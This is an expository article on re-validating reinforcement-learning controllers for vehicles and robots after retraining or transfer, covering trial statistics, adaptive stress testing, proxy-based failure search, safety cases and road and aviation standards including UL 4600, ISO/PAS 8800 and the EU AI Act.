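The requirement must specify the system, the operating conditions, the event that counts as a failure and the tolerated failure rate. For the braking car, it might be at most one collision in 10,000 approaches, at speeds up to 20 m/s, on roads where the brakes achieve a deceleration of 4 to 8 m/s². Before seeing any results, the engineer should write down the requirement and everything that has changed since the last release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate a robot's earlier approval, including fine-tuning, new payloads, recalibrated sensors and new tasks. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which repeat tests that an earlier version passed. A change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or the hazards it meets may require re-evaluating the whole system.

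If the old task remains in use, the old and new controllers should be tested on it in the same scenes with the same disturbances. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, only the new controller crashes in 12 and only the old one crashes in 2. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this unfavourable to the new controller would have a probability of about 0.6%, so the update has very probably made the car less safe. Some tests should also start in safety-critical states, which ordinary runs may never reach.

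Next, the engineer varies each changed quantity over the expected range and a little beyond it. The car that learned to brake 55 m from the obstacle stops in time from 20 m/s if the brakes achieve at least

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times55}\approx3.6\ \text{m/s}^2$$

On an icy road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the car crashes. The engineer can retrain it to brake earlier or limit its speed on such roads to 18 m/s, from which it stops in 54 m. The speed limit works only if the car can detect the ice. Tests should also vary the traffic, since SRATRL crashed nine times as often among recorded vehicles as in medium simulated traffic.

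After engineers search for failures in simulation, they begin supervised trials at low speed in a small area, with a person ready to intervene. Each intervention should count as a failure unless a replay shows that the controller would have avoided an accident on its own. These trials also test the simulator. If the real car needs more room to stop than any simulated car did, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the earlier tests.

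| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Old task | Less safe than before | Retrain, or keep the old weights for the old task |
| Changed conditions | Fails only in conditions that the system can detect and avoid | Restrict use |
| Changed conditions | Fails within conditions that it must handle | Retrain |
| Failure search | Finds failures likely enough to exceed the tolerated rate | Retrain, or restrict use if the system can avoid the situation |
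| Failure search | Finds only failures too unlikely to exceed the rate | Continue, and keep these cases as regression tests |
| Supervised trials | A person has to prevent an accident | Stop, then retrain or restrict use |
| All | Every requirement met with enough trials | Release for the tested conditions only |

Retraining produces a new controller, so the tests start again. A better average score is no reason to skip them.

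### How many trials a claim needs

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a failure, a controller's true failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. At one minute per trial, that is 500 hours of operation, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a road. However, simulated trials put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator, and after 200 failure-free trials on the real car, its failure rate could still be 1.5%.

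Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed to support the same claim. The upper limit on the failure probability after $n$ trials is about $4.7/n$ with one failure and $6.3/n$ with two, so supporting a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 or 63,000 trials, respectively. The engineer has to choose the number of trials and the permitted number of failures in advance, because adding trials after each failure until the result looks good enough gives an unsafe controller several chances to pass.

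Testing many controllers and choosing one that passes raises the chance of releasing an unsafe one. A controller with a failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure. If an engineer trains 20 controllers that are all this unsafe and tests each one 100 times, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. After choosing a controller, the engineer should therefore test it in a new set of trials.

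The trials must also be independent and resemble real operation. Repeating one scene 100 times in a simulator without randomness counts as a single trial. If the engineer tests 64 combinations of mass and friction and sees no failures in 100 trials of each, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3% for any one combination chosen beforehand. To be 95% confident about all 64 at once, the engineer has to raise the limit for each to about 7%.

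### Why trials on the old task don't count

Suppose the car has completed 29,900 clean approaches on dry roads and 100 on wet ones. Adding them gives 30,000, apparently enough for a claim of 1 in 10,000. But that claim holds only if wet roads make up about one approach in 300, as they did in the tests. If they make up 20% of real approaches, the overall failure rate is

$$p=0.8\,p_{\text{dry}}+0.2\,p_{\text{wet}}$$

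After the 100 wet trials, $p_{\text{wet}}$ could still be as high as 3%, which alone would add 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate, 60 times the claimed limit.

Fine-tuning makes the old trials even less relevant, because they tested a network with different weights. They can support a claim about the new controller only with an argument that connects the two controllers' failure rates. Cloete and colleagues' limit on action probabilities provides such an argument when the controller returns to the old task, but the limit quickly becomes too loose to use. A formal proof that still holds after fine-tuning can replace some trials. Even without such an argument, the old results help in choosing tests, since situations that nearly caused a crash before should be tested early on the new task.

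### Failure search by reinforcement learning

Random trials rarely reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing searches for such failures by training a second controller to make the first one fail. The method needs a simulator but no access to the tested controller's weights. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a well-known application, in which Lee and colleagues searched for the most likely flight paths that would make a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system fail.

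At each step, the adversary observes the state and chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed. The tested controller reacts and the simulator moves to the next state $s'$. In Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, the adversary's reward is

$$R(s,x,s')=\lambda\log p(x\,|\,s)+\mathbb{1}\{s'\in E\}$$

where $E$ is the set of failures, $p(x\,|\,s)$ is the natural probability of the disturbance and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The second term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first term makes unlikely disturbances costly, so the adversary learns to cause failures that could plausibly happen.

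In their driving test, a pedestrian accelerates in each of four directions with probability 0.01 per step and otherwise keeps a steady speed. With $\lambda=0.01$ and no discount, a crash after 20 steps scores about 0.90 if the sequence includes two accelerations and 0.54 if it includes ten. From a given starting position, the sequence with two accelerations has a natural probability of about 1 in 21,000. That is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but three such sequences would together exceed it, so the engineer needs to know how many similar sequences also end in a crash.

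The search results can't be used in the $3/n$ calculation, because the situations the adversary chooses don't occur with the same frequency in real life. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the controller is safe, since the adversary may have trained too briefly or lacked the right kind of disturbance.

### Reusing earlier searches

Each new version of a controller needs another search, and Corso and Kochenderfer treated this as a transfer problem too. They kept the network from every earlier search, which estimates the value $Q_i$ of each disturbance, and combined these networks with a new one:

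$$\hat Q(s)=w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{new}}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(s)\,g_x^{(i)}\Big(Q_i\big(g_s^{(i)}(s)\big)\Big)$$

The weights $w_i(s)$ add up to 1 and depend on the state, so the search can rely on an old network in one situation and the new network in another. The search also learns two linear transformations, $g_s$ and $g_x$, which can help when two systems fail in mirrored ways, for example because one car has a blind spot on its left and the other on its right. A2T, a simpler version of the method, omits these transformations.

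The experiments used a gridworld, where the adversary tried to collide with another agent, and a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. In each setting, one series of systems improved from version to version, and another contained equally capable systems with different weaknesses. The researchers compared the transfer methods with a search from scratch and counted the steps needed to nearly match that search's best performance.

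| Series | Result |
|---|---|
| Gridworld, improving agent | A2T needed up to 50% fewer steps on some versions |
| Car, shrinking blind spot | A2T needed less than a tenth of the steps in some cases |
| Gridworld, different agents | A2T needed more steps than a search from scratch; with the transformations, up to 50% fewer |

With plain fine-tuning, the search performed better at first but ended up worse than a search from scratch in three of the four series. Corso and Kochenderfer retrained only the last layer, so this result may not apply to fine-tuning the whole network. They also did not count the computation used in the earlier searches.

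The evidence for neural controllers is thin because only the improving gridworld agent had learned its behaviour through deep reinforcement learning. The car followed hand-written rules, and the researchers improved it by narrowing its blind spot from 30° to 6°. They also left the question of which kinds of failure each method found to future work.

That omission matters because a reused search is guided only by weaknesses found in earlier tests. Suppose those tests found that gusts could crash a drone by pushing it into a wall. If the drone now carries a slung payload, it may also crash when it stops suddenly and the payload swings into the wall. A reused search could keep finding crashes caused by gusts, and so score well, without ever testing a sudden stop. The engineer should reserve part of the testing budget for a search from scratch and for situations unlike any already tested.

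*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes one way to find such situations, called adaptive random testing. It picks new tests far from those the controller has already passed, on the assumption that failures cluster together. It can explore situations that have had little testing even when testers don't know what kind of failure to expect, though it may still miss an isolated failure.

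### Newer ways to use cheap tests

*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) speeds up both the search for failures and the simulations. The method learns which scenario settings tend to cause failures and which of 16 simulator settings can be simplified without losing too much accuracy. The researchers also tested whether reusing what it had learned about the simulator settings sped up the search in new driving scenarios.

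A more recent method comes from Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. It uses a cheap stand-in, or proxy, to decide which expensive tests to run on the target system. The proxy can be a simulator or a related controller, so an engineer could use the old controller to look for weaknesses in the new one. A failure of the proxy doesn't count as a failure of the target. It only changes the target's predicted risk:

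$$\hat\mu=\bar y_{\text{target}}+\beta\,\big(\bar y_{\text{proxy, extra}}-\bar y_{\text{proxy, paired}}\big)$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{target}}$ is the average risk that a model trained on earlier target tests predicts for similar scenarios. The brackets contain the proxy's average risk in extra samples minus its average in the samples that have a matching target prediction. The factor $\beta$ grows with the correlation between the two systems. If the model predicts a risk of 0.4, the proxy averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and $\beta=0.5$, the corrected risk is $0.4+0.5(0.7-0.5)=0.5$. If the systems are unrelated, $\beta$ is zero and the proxy has no influence. The method also favours scenarios far from earlier tests, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

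The new method selected tests using a simulator as the proxy for a four-legged Unitree Go2. About 60% of these tests revealed a failure to follow the commanded speed, compared with 50% for a competing method, but this difference is no larger than the variation between the two runs of each method. The new method also found severe failures in 20% of its tests, while the competing method found none. Each run was limited to 30 tests.

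The benefit depended on how well the proxy matched the target. In a test of failures to detect vehicles in driving images, the correlation between the two was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of tests that revealed failures from 14% to 24%. In a motion-planning test, the correlation was about 0.15 in the regions with failures, and the proxy helped little. After a large change in dynamics, an old controller may be an equally poor proxy. In a grasping task, Parashar and colleagues found scenes where the target failed but the proxy succeeded, so searching the proxy alone would have missed those failures.

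### Updating the safety case

Test results usually become part of a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Transferring a controller changes the application, the environment or the system, so part of the argument may no longer hold.

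Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, note that current practice would require a complete new assessment after retraining, because even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects. They propose reassessing only the affected parts:

1. Record the assumptions behind the original safety case and monitor them during operation.
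2. When an assumption fails, or a developer wants to change the model, have experts assess which parts of the argument are affected.
3. Restrict the system's use, or retrain the model and repeat the affected assessments.
4. Update the safety case and the monitors before releasing the system again.

A road-sign detector may be accurate only up to a certain amount of fog. A moisture sensor can warn when the air gets too damp, and the operator can keep the car off the road in those conditions without retraining the detector. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) automate part of the assessment in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*. They label the parts of the safety argument and express each piece of evidence as a measurable quantity or a logical formula, so that a program can highlight the evidence that a change has invalidated. They illustrate this with the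 camera-based emergency brake of a factory vehicle.

These proposals save work only if the engineer can tell which parts a change has left intact. This is hard with a neural network unless the engineer repeats many of the tests.

### Standards for road vehicles

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The current edition (UL, 2023) covers the product's whole life, including updates, upgrades and changes in its surroundings. It requires a safety case but doesn't specify what level of risk society should accept, so conforming to it is no substitute for a numerical target.

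The standard allows a developer to exclude difficult conditions but requires an argument that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, the safety case for a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow still has to cover unexpected snow, for instance by showing that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough where it operates. If the company moves the vehicle to a snowier city, the second claim may fail even though the software hasn't changed. The standard doesn't cover the safety that a human supervisor adds during road tests of prototypes, so the engineer needs a separate argument for supervised trials.

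Moving a vehicle to new places is also difficult to document. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* found no established method for describing operating conditions in a form suited to safety engineering, and no guidance on how detailed the description should be. For example, the category "road" may be too broad if the old tests covered only dry asphalt.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles. One clause covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and another covers periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification requires reapproval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. Under that reading, even a brief fine-tuning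 run requires reapproval.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the specification assumes that engineers have already used other standards to convert the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that this conversion isn't available for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. An engineer could then repeat every test of the network and still not know what failure rate it has to achieve.

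### European rules on aviation and retraining

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. The proposal addresses AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. It could therefore apply to a controller that learned by imitation, but not yet to most of the drone controllers that learn by trial and error in simulation.

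Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives examples of changes that affect compliance, such as an update that makes a system noticeably less accurate or robust. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider.

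For cars and aircraft, these rules mostly take effect through separate vehicle and aviation laws. Where the Act applies directly, a provider will have to declare the accuracy users can expect, from December 2027 at the earliest. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes adding an upper limit on the probability of failure.

A provider that plans for retraining has to describe in advance how future versions may change and perform. Thorough tests of one controller can't support that description, because another training run can produce a worse controller. If the provider retrains the controller 20 times by the same procedure and every version passes, it can be 95% confident that no more than 14% of future versions would fail. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successful runs, and a transfer to a new task would need its own series of runs.
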